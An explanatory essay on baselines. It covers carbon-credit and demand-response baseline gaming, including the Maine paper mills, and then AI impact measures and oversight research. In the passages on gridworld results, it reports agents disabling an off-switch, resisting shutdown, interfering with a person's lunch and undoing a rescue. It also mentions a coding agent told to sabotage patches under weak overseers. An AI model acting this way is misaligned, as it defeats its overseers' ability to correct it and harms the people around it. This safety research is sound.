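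The panel also suggested a cap of 1.2% for plants that burned the gas from their other, uncredited production lines. Its note gives an example of how a plant might exploit this. If the credited lines made 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, the higher cap would allow 702,000 extra credits. To qualify, the plant would have to burn at least 702,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from the uncredited lines. A small line making 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a 2% waste rate would yield only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but raising the waste rate to 3% would yield exactly 702,000. The panel therefore added a minimum size for the uncredited lines.

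The CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011) announced a revised method that November. *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), by the environmental campaign group EIA, said the new method cut the credits by two-thirds but left the incentive to overproduce. By then the EU, a major buyer, had decided to ban HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system starting in January 2013, with a short transition for older credits. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011), which set out the ban, gave the risk of extra HCFC-22 production as one reason and said that the more advanced developing countries could pay for such cheap reductions themselves.

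Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that a better baseline would not have solved the problem. Suppose a developer can build a plant that emits 100 tonnes, or 10 with a filter, and that loses money unless it gets credits. The developer's next-best business would emit 5. The regulator knows this and would like to refuse the credits. But once the plant exists, refusing them would mean emissions of 100 tonnes instead of 10, so the regulator grants them. The developer foresees this and builds the plant, and emissions are 10 instead of 5. In Calel's model, repeating the interaction doesn't help the regulator, because a developer who always builds always gets the best payoff.

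The argument is sound, but regulators were better able to refuse credits than the model assumes. The CDM credited only HCFC-22 plants that had been operating before 2005, which removed the reward for building new ones, and the EU did carry out its ban.

### Two paper mills in Maine

Electricity markets have produced the best-documented cases of baseline inflation, because the regulator could obtain the companies' records. From 2005, the grid operator ISO New England paid large customers to draw less power from the grid on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. A customer's first baseline was its average draw over five business days. The baseline was then updated with the customer's actual use, excluding weekends, holidays and days when the operator had accepted the customer's offer to cut.

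That exclusion prevented the ratchet effect, in which a mill that really cut its use would have lowered its own later baseline. But it also let a customer freeze its baseline for as long as its offers were accepted every day. The lowest permitted offer was $50 per MWh, and in 2007 the market price was nearly always higher, so an offer at $50 was almost always accepted.

Two paper mills with their own generators inflated their baselines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission covers the cases in two orders, both titled *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*, one for Rumford Paper (2013) and one for Lincoln Paper and Tissue (2016). Each mill turned its generator down during the five baseline days and bought the missing power from the grid. Lincoln did so just before 7 each morning and turned the generator up again just after 6 in the evening. Once the baseline was set, both mills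 went back to normal generation, offered a reduction on almost every working day for six months, and collected payments for the difference between the baseline and their normal grid use.

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Generator turned down by | 30–40 MW | 3 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | $120,000 | about $10,000 |
| Payments the mill received | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Cost to New England customers | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
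| Civil penalty | $10 million | $5 million |

Rumford got back about 24 times what it had spent, and Lincoln about 38 times. Middlemen received the difference between the third and fourth rows. Rumford's managers had repeatedly asked their consultant whether the plan was legitimate, and he assured them that it was.

Both companies went bankrupt, so the penalties were less severe than they look. Rumford admitted the facts without admitting or denying a violation, and FERC settled for $3,036,419. Of that, $200,000 was a penalty and the rest was repayment of what the mill had received. Lincoln denied intending to mislead anyone. FERC ruled against it in 2013 and went to court to enforce the order, but Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015. In the 2016 settlement, Lincoln also admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. FERC became one of its creditors, and it was uncertain how much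 FERC would recover.

FERC also pursued the consultants who devised Rumford's plan. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists penalties of $7.5 million for the firm, Competitive Energy Services, and $1.25 million for its managing member, Richard Silkman. The firm disputed the accusations and told a Maine reporter, Turkel, that FERC's case would not survive a fair hearing in court.

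ISO New England ended the practice in February 2008 by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per MWh, so that the market would often reject offers and baselines would move again. Lincoln's records suggest that baselines would adjust fairly quickly. Its offers had failed on only seven days in six months, mostly because it missed the deadline, yet its baseline fell from 19.39 to 17.73 MW. That 1.66 MW drop was more than half of the 3 MW by which Lincoln had turned down its generator, though other changes at the mill may have contributed.

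### Forests and forecasts of clearing

Forest projects sell credits for the difference between forecast and actual clearing. Suppose a project forecasts that 1,000 hectares of its forest would be cleared without protection, but only 300 are. It sells credits for the other 700. If a similar unprotected forest lost 400 hectares over the same years, the project probably saved about 100, and the credits for the remaining 600 represent no reduction in clearing.

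Thales West and co-authors made this kind of comparison for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon in 2020, and for 26 sites in six countries in 2023. Each comparison used a weighted mix of other areas with a similar history of clearing (a synthetic control). In Brazil, the projects' baselines were consistently higher than the amount of clearing in the comparison areas. In the 2023 study, most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

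The gap could have come from an honest mistake. Clearing fell across the Brazilian Amazon around the time these projects began, so even an unbiased forecast based on earlier years would have been too high. It could also have come from a favourable choice of method. If one approved method forecasts 500 hectares of clearing, another 700 and a third 1,000, a developer can double the baseline by picking the third instead of the first, with no change in actual clearing. A landowner could also influence the baseline by clearing forest in the years on which the forecast is based. West and co-authors measured the whole gap without separating its causes, so their results are no evidence that anyone did this, whereas the Russian chemical plants did make extra gas.

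Critics, including Verra, the largest certifier of such projects, replied that the comparison areas were poor matches for the projects and that global satellite maps record forest loss badly in some regions. These objections are reasonable because a synthetic control is also only an estimate of Y(0). But they would explain large errors in both directions more easily than errors that mostly favor the seller.

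Verra nevertheless changed its rules in 2023. The new method forecasts deforestation from data for a whole region, then uses a risk map to divide that forecast among the projects. Developers can no longer choose whichever method suits them best. The regional forecast can still be wrong, and landowners will be most eager to enrol where they know the map overstates the risk.

### Baselines that are harder to inflate

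A third party can set baselines for electricity customers in the same way, for instance by using the average consumption of similar firms outside the scheme. No customer can then raise its baseline by wasting power, but customers can still decide whether to join based on whether the baseline favors them. Suppose three factories normally use 40, 50 and 60 MWh a day and all get a baseline of 50. The first joins and collects money for 10 MWh a day without changing anything. The third would have to save 10 MWh a day before it earned anything, so it stays out, even if it could have saved 8 MWh very cheaply.

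Another proposal still measures the baseline from the customer's own meter, but picks the baseline days at random and reveals them only afterwards. A customer who wants to be sure of inflating the baseline must then waste power on every day that might count. Inflating the baseline cost the Rumford mill $24,000 a day. If the operator had drawn its five baseline days from 60 candidates, inflating all 60 would have cost the mill $1.44 million, and it would still have made a profit of about $1.4 million. The operator would have needed at least 119 candidate days to make the plan unprofitable.

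A third design asks customers to state their own baselines and checks them on days when the operator does not ask for a cut. Say the operator calls on a customer with probability q, pays r for each MWh below the stated baseline, and on the other days charges a penalty f for each MWh by which actual use differs from the statement. Overstating by 1 MWh gains the customer qr on average and costs (1 − q)f, so honesty pays if

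(1 − q)f ≥ qr.

With q at 10% and r at $100, a penalty of just over $11 is enough.

A customer can escape the penalty, though, by actually wasting the extra power on days without a call. If that costs $80 per MWh, the effective penalty can never exceed $80, however large f is. When the operator calls on only 10% of days, the waste costs 0.9 × $80 = $72 on average and gains $10, so the customer loses money by doing it. When the operator calls on 60% of days, the waste costs $32 and gains $60, so the penalty no longer deters the customer. In Maine, the operator accepted the mills' offers almost every day.

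### What it costs to imitate another customer

All of these schemes discourage customers from pretending by making it expensive. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a customer can gain by pretending to have different preferences. In its setting, which differs slightly from a consumption baseline, a regulator pays people to make a greener choice, such as cycling, and offers more to those who seem to need more persuasion. A keen cyclist might therefore act like a committed driver for a while to get a better offer.

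Earlier models let the cyclist simply claim to be a driver. Araldo and colleagues have the regulator learn from observed choices, so the cyclist has to keep taking the car. The net advantage in round t is the gain from better offers minus the cost of making choices the cyclist dislikes. They prove that

gain in round t ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2).

R is the difference in value to the cyclist, while imitating the driver, between the best and the worst offer. D measures how much a single choice can reveal about which type the regulator is facing (formally, the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' choice probabilities). If C is the lowest cost of imitation in any round, pretending can't pay as long as

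t < 1 + (2/D) × (C/R)².

If C is 0.2, R is 0.5 and D is 0.05, for example, the right-hand side is 7.4, so the cyclist loses by pretending in each of the first seven rounds. After that, the formula allows a gain but doesn't guarantee one.

A smaller D lengthens the protected period, so Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator who is worse at telling people apart may be safer from manipulation. But when D is small because the two types are alike, imitation is also easier, so C shrinks too. For small differences between the types, the two effects roughly cancel in the formula.

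In simulations based on real travel choices in London, with payments of up to £0.90 a trip, travellers gained by pretending to be another type if the regulator believed them at once, but did better by being honest if it had to learn from their behaviour. The simulated travellers pick one type to imitate and stick to it, which is a strong assumption because a cleverer traveller might pretend only when it matters.

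The Rumford mill operated for five days as if its generator were weaker than it was, until the grid operator stopped measuring its baseline. This cost the mill $24,000 a day, slightly more than the roughly $22,000 per working day it received in payments. The scheme would have lost money if the operator had kept measuring, because the mill would have had to keep operating that way.

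## Which baseline should an AI impact measure use?

The Rumford mill earned more the further its power use fell below its baseline. AI impact measures instead penalize an agent for moving the world away from a baseline. They are meant to discourage side effects that nobody thought to forbid. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room can easily reward it for arriving, but probably won't think to mention the vase in its path or the open paint tin. A general penalty for disturbing things could discourage the robot from knocking over either one.

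### A price on disturbance

Most of this work uses the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The state s describes the agent's whole world at one moment. The agent picks an action a, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward r. One available action is to do nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Victoria Krakovna and four co-authors at DeepMind, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a deviation penalty from the reward:

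r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance of the actual state from it, and β sets how heavily that distance counts.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot forbidden to do anything irreversible could not make an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. Suppose instead that the robot's penalty is β times the distance, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs adds a one-off distance of 0.5. Walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, and an omelette earns 50 points. With β at 10, the penalty for each breakage is 5 points, so the robot walks round the vase and still makes the omelette. With β at 1 it breaks both the vase and the eggs, and with β at 200 it makes no omelette.

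### Measuring the distance

The obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ at 1 (the undiscounted version), R is the highest probability of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(s; s′).

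This measure treats all irreversible damage alike. One broken vase puts the original state out of reach for good, and so do a hundred, so after the first vase the robot has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

This is the average amount by which states are harder to reach from where the agent is than from the baseline.

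In a room with ten vases and γ at 1, the agent can at first reach every combination of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the combinations in which it is whole, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking a second rules out half of the rest, raising the distance to 0.75, and after k vases it is 1 − (½)ᵏ. The measure does distinguish breaking one vase from breaking two, but breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. Giving more weight to the states people care about, which the paper suggests for future work, might help.

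Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. If Vᵢ(s) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could still collect from state s, the distance in its simplest form is

d(s; s′) = average over i of |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|.

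Suppose one auxiliary goal is arranging flowers, worth 10 with a whole vase and 0 without one, and another is sweeping the floor, worth 8 normally and 6 with shards on it. Breaking the vase changes these values by 10 and 2, so its distance is the average, (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that affects many arbitrary goals probably also affects the goal the designer should have specified. Their measure counts both gains and losses in ability, whereas relative reachability counts only losses.

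A distance measure that ignores what people value can still penalize harmless effects more than harmful ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste beyond what an idle plant would release. The system would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen.

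### The sushi belt

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on. This works well if only the agent changes the world. But in one of Krakovna's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. It receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the dish itself, so it takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

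Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The same penalty would give a household robot a reason to stop its owner from eating lunch. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna added that an agent might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable.

### The rescued vase

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

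The counterfactual baseline fails in a second conveyor belt example, where the belt carries a vase that will break at the end and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is then penalized for every further step in which the vase is whole. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase in safety. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, it loses only 2. The agent keeps the 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back, which is known as offsetting. Reducing β doesn't solve the problem, because even at 0.01 points a step the agent still loses fewer points by destroying the vase it has just rescued.

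### Comparing one action at a time

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. This baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything the same up to its latest action, and then done nothing instead. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it there.

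This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so little seems to have changed. By the time the vase breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty.

The remedy is to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state with a weighted average along its rollout:

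(1 − γ) × [V(now) + γV(after 1 idle step) + γ²V(after 2 idle steps) + …].

The vase breaks in the actual rollout but not in the baseline rollout, so the agent is now penalized for the damage when it puts the vase on the belt. A lasting effect that begins k steps later gets γᵏ of its full weight. With γ at 0.99, an effect delayed by two steps gets 98% of its full weight, but one delayed by 300 steps gets only 5%.

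In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Without a rollout, disabling it in the first step seems to make little difference, because an agent that waited could still disable it in the second. The penalty is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which would be 250 at the γ of 0.996 that they use in their experiments.

### What happened in the gridworlds

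Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and distance measure in small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. Besides the two conveyor belts, they used a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box movable.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

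| Distance measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Fails box | Fails vase and box | Fails box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Fails box | Fails box | Fails box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Fails sushi | Fails vase | Passes all |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Fails sushi | Passes all | Passes all |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Fails sushi | Fails vase | Passes all |

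The fourth row contains an exception to the rule that the inaction baseline causes offsetting. In its undiscounted form, relative reachability ignores anything the agent could undo, and it can always put the vase back. The rescue therefore costs nothing, and there is nothing to offset. This works only if the measure counts losses alone, because a version that also counted gains in reachability failed the vase test. It also means that the agent pays nothing for damage that would take years to repair, as long as repair is possible. (A version of attainable utility that counted only losses avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers put down to incomplete learning.)

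Unreachability passed the sushi test by accident. The agent could not restore the exact starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behavior.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where the worst combinations scored 0. In those two worlds, a badly chosen baseline was worse than having no impact measure. A good measure brought a large improvement only in the box world, where the agent without a penalty scored 0.

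Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts of up to nine steps, passed all five. With the starting state as its baseline, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off-switch, because staying on increases what an agent can do. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

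The two teams got different results with the starting-state baseline in the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues' agent left the switch alone under every penalty they paired with that baseline, while Turner's agent disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Turner's agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1, and the default was 0.67, whereas Krakovna's team chose the best weight (β) from a wide range. But on Turner's scale, an agent with a weight above 1 also never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent's reward is 1 minus the weight, which is negative.

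These experiments used tiny worlds. Turner's agents had four moves and could also do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. Krakovna's agents had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, and a grid with 100 positions and ten objects that can each be whole or broken has 102,400 states and more than ten billion pairs. Attainable utility is easier to scale up because it needs only one learned value function per auxiliary goal. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna named SafeLife, a more complex game environment, as the hardest test of impact measures so far and said the results there were encouraging.

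The tuning of β is also somewhat suspect, because the researchers picked the best value using the correct behaviour they had written down for each world. A designer who could specify the correct behaviour for a real kitchen would have little need for an impact measure.

### Who arranged the world?

Each baseline can be read as a guess about why the world already suits human purposes, and Turner and colleagues spell these guesses out. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived, as in a tidy archive where any change is probably damage. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way, such as a person eating lunch, will arrange things well if the agent doesn't interfere.

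The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Once the robot has moved a vase to a shelf, the vase's owner may put flowers in it and plan around its new place, so the useful comparison is with the world as it now stands. This is the most realistic of the three assumptions for an agent that works among people for months. It is less convincing for the first few seconds after an action, when nobody has had time to react.

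### When undoing something is right

Krakovna told AXRP that she had once thought the stepwise baseline was the best option but no longer considered it a good idea. In her example, a robot has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase indoors. The robot should close the door behind it, which is also a kind of offsetting.

Count the broken vase as a distance of 1 and ignore the door itself.

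| Baseline | Robot leaves the door open | Robot closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 for every step after the vase breaks | 0 |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, counting gains and losses | 1 | 2 |

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the measure penalizes the robot for the predicted loss of the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. If the measure also counts gains, it penalizes the robot again for saving the vase, because that is a second change from what would have happened. The robot would then score better by leaving the door open.

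Lindner and colleagues argue that whether the robot should undo an effect depends on how that effect relates to the task. The robot opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it. It should leave the rescued vase intact, because a whole vase was the purpose of the rescue. It is difficult to get an agent to make this distinction.

Krakovna suggested returning to the inaction baseline and improving the task reward, so that the agent earns reward in every state where the rescued vase is whole. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. The agent would also gain by resisting shutdown, since it would go on collecting reward. Lindner and colleagues would prefer to use a causal graph of the environment to stop the agent from undoing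 the effects of reaching its goal, but this requires such a graph and a task with a clear goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing over that period. A robot that planned an hour ahead would have a reason to close the door, but not to tear down a shed it built last year. Naiff and Goel note that reversing old changes can do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. The compromise seems the most practical of the proposals, though the agent would still miss any effect that begins after the period ends, and someone has to choose how long the period is.

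### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but in Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash. Measured against that baseline, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A measure that also counts gains could be even worse, because staying on the road is very different from crashing, so the agent would receive a large penalty each time it steered.

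Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe in tasks that need continuous control. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it is computed at every step as if the driver had just let go of the wheel. Going back to the starting state doesn't always help, because the car is already moving in that state if the AI system takes over from a human driver on the motorway.

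Rollouts have a similar flaw, since they simulate the agent acting once and then stopping. In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot that jumps is scored without the landing it has planned. The researchers suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. That would include the landing, but the penalty for an action would then depend on how well the agent behaves afterwards.

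"Doing nothing" may not have a clear meaning. A gridworld includes an action for it, but Krakovna told AXRP that the real world has no well-defined equivalent. A robot arm holding a tray could do nothing by keeping still or by going limp. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an early inaction baseline in 2017, avoided the question by imagining that nobody had ever switched the agent on. That is clearer, but it is a different counterfactual, because people may behave differently around a machine that is on, even if it never moves.

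The main alternative is a competent default policy, such as following the road. The agent would then be penalised for spilling the coffee, because the default driver would not have spilled any. Lindner and colleagues propose having experts design such policies, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Using such a policy also removes part of the appeal of impact measures, which was that the designer would not have to describe good behaviour in detail. A default that is safe on every road and in all weather is already a detailed description of good driving.

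### Weather and luck

Even a safe default causes problems in a chaotic world. If moving a robot's arm changes next month's weather, the actual world will eventually differ from the baseline in thousands of ways, whatever the robot does. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent either to do nothing or, with a lower penalty weight β, to cause real damage because the penalty barely affects its choices. A better physics model makes this worse, because the agent can then predict more of the irrelevant differences.

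They take up Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. The robot can't predict which days its arm movement will make rainy, so the probability of rain on any given day stays the same and the robot receives no penalty. As of 2021, they knew of no impact measure that did this.

Krakovna sees a problem with using an average over possible outcomes as the baseline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and eats the sushi. The baseline then contains 90% of a dish, so when the person does walk in, letting them eat looks like a large deviation, and the agent again has a reason to interfere. Comparing the agent's outcome probabilities with the baseline's before anyone arrives avoids this, but it can miss harmful behavior. An agent that always saved the sushi from the person, and destroyed it one time in nine when nobody came, would keep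 the chance of losing it at exactly 10%. It would receive no penalty, although it did the wrong thing every time it acted. Krakovna would prefer to compare each outcome with what would have happened in that particular case. This can be done in a simulation by replaying the same random numbers, but it can't be done in the real world.

### Recent versions

Work since 2025 has mostly kept the stepwise comparison and changed other parts of the method. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of attainable utility that counts only losses. Their agent crosses a 7-by-5 grid and can take a short cut by smashing a large water vat. In the simplest world, about 4% of vats survived when the agent had no penalty, compared with 99.5% when it had one.

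The researchers then put a person inside the vat. The agent without the penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. The agent with the penalty did so in 0.3%. The person stays trapped in its baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for breaking the vat but not for leaving them there. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. A penalty for deviating from inaction gives an agent no reason to help anyone, so another part of the reward has to provide one.

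*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a belief-based form of attainable utility into an agent that is meant to accept correction. The design ranks several aims, and the agent pursues its task only among the options that do best on all the higher ones, including the impact penalty. This removes the need to choose β, but it also means that even a tiny increase in the penalty outweighs any amount of task reward, which could stop the agent from doing ordinary tasks such as making an omelette.

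Most designers would keep a weight, β, and try to find a good value for it. The usual method is to start with a very high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction can turn an idle agent into a harmful one.

### Trials on language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working, and they have tried their method on language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, each give a score qᵢ to every action the agent is considering. One action, a₀, is the safe baseline. The penalty for action a is

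Δ(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(a₀)| + |q₂(a) − q₂(a₀)| + …,

and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is its own estimate of usefulness and λ does the job of β. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. With α at 10% and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near 10%.

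Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If λ* is 0.8, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term after 100 steps is 9 percentage points. The guarantee is therefore loose at first and tightens with time.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games annotated for unethical acts such as theft and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of problem. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

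| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, and the loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small lead over the unpenalized agent means little. In a separate test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, weaker overseers limited how often a coding agent told to sabotage its work got a flawed patch accepted.

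The games have no do-nothing option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. Further calls to Sonnet counted each action's violations, and the loss was the number above that minimum. The baseline action was harmless by definition. This avoids the problem of the driver who lets go of the wheel, but only because a judge has already identified which actions are harmful. Outside such a game, a designer would have to find a reliable judge and an action that is safe in every situation. Overman and Bayati also caution that the method controls an average and suits rare catastrophes less well. For example, one disaster in a thousand steps would easily meet a 5% target.

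*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a guard that stops language-model agents from making tool calls that are hard to reverse. It resembles the unreachability measure, but it blocks actions instead of penalizing them. The paper notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as destructive, but that this label is only advisory. Unlike relative reachability in a gridworld, neither POLAR nor Overman and Bayati's method calculates which future states an agent could still reach.

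### How far below the baseline is a catastrophe?

Marklund and colleagues, who count anything below the value with no agent deployed (V₀) as harm, also grade how bad the harm is. A robot that knocks over one vase falls below V₀ too, so they add a second reference point, orthogonal value, V⊥, to separate accidents from catastrophes. It is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, this could mean random blocks where the players' city had been. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

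V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥).

(This η is unrelated to Overman and Bayati's.) At η = 1, the agent has destroyed everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

In their worked example, a grid where people gradually move the world towards a state they like, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the state of the world when the agent arrives, and 3.7 comes from improvements people would later make without it. An agent that froze this world on arrival would receive no penalty under the starting-state baseline, even though it would leave people with 4.1 instead of 7.8, which is 47% of the way to catastrophe.

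## Can an AI agent move its own baseline?

The agent that freezes the world on arrival avoids its penalty without changing the baseline. It can't change that baseline, because the state of the world at switch-on is already in the past. The inaction baseline changes over time, but the agent can't change it either, because it describes a world in which the agent never acts. Both baselines are unriggable in the sense defined earlier.

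That argument has one gap. The inaction baseline has to be estimated, often with the agent's own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't tamper with this model.

The stepwise inaction baseline starts from a state that the agent has already changed. This is deliberate, since the robot leaves the rescued vase alone only because the baseline now includes the rescue. But the baseline also includes the agent's harmful changes.

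### The open door and the red light

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives two examples, one of which is the shopping robot from the last section. The robot has no reason to close the front door because the door is already open in the stepwise baseline.

The other example is a car that starts at A on a straight road and earns a reward for reaching B. It has to accelerate to start moving, and then it keeps rolling at a constant speed if it does nothing. On the way, it comes to a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The car can do nothing and hit the pedestrian, or it can brake, wait and accelerate again.

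The distance measure counts hitting the pedestrian as 1 and ignores the car's position. The first three rows use the stepwise baseline with rollouts.

| | Car drives through the light | Car stops and waits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for accelerating at A | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty at the light, counting only losses | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty at the light, counting gains and losses | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty with the inaction baseline | 1 for every step after the collision | 0 |

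As with the open door, the rollout penalizes the predicted harm in advance, and preventing the harm later doesn't remove the penalty. Driving on at the light therefore adds no further penalty. If the measure counts only losses, stopping and driving on carry the same penalty, so the car's choice depends on the reward. With B worth 10 points and γ at 0.99, stopping for two steps lowers the car's reward by about 0.2 points, so it drives on.

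A heavier penalty wouldn't help. It would lower the score for leaving A until the car stayed parked, but it would never make braking score better than not braking.

### Penalizing delayed effects without rewarding offsetting

Krakovna attributes this to a conflict between two of the designer's goals. The penalty should cover delayed effects, but it should not make the agent undo what it was asked to do. The stepwise baseline meets the second goal by taking everything that has already happened as given, which is also why it gives the car no reason to brake. Braking undoes the effect of accelerating, just as putting the vase back on the belt undoes the rescue, and the baseline treats both the same way.

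A commenter on the post asked whether the measure should also account for how good the baseline is, since the default outcome is sometimes fine and sometimes kills a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline is only meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. Specifying what ought to happen would require human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. This is a good defence of the inaction baseline but a weaker one of the stepwise baseline, which after the first step also filters out effects that the agent did cause.

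Alex Turner suggested training a less capable policy to serve as the default at each step, so that the baseline would show what normally happens. He also liked the idea of comparing each new state with the current one, but saw that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because a running agent would count its own shutdown as a large change.

Krakovna prefers the solution from the last section, which combines the inaction baseline with a reward for every state in which the task remains done. If the designer can't write such a reward, she proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The restarted baseline begins at the rewarded state and runs forward with the agent doing nothing. An early summary of the post described the baseline as the last rewarded state itself, but she corrected this because a frozen state would bring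 back interference.

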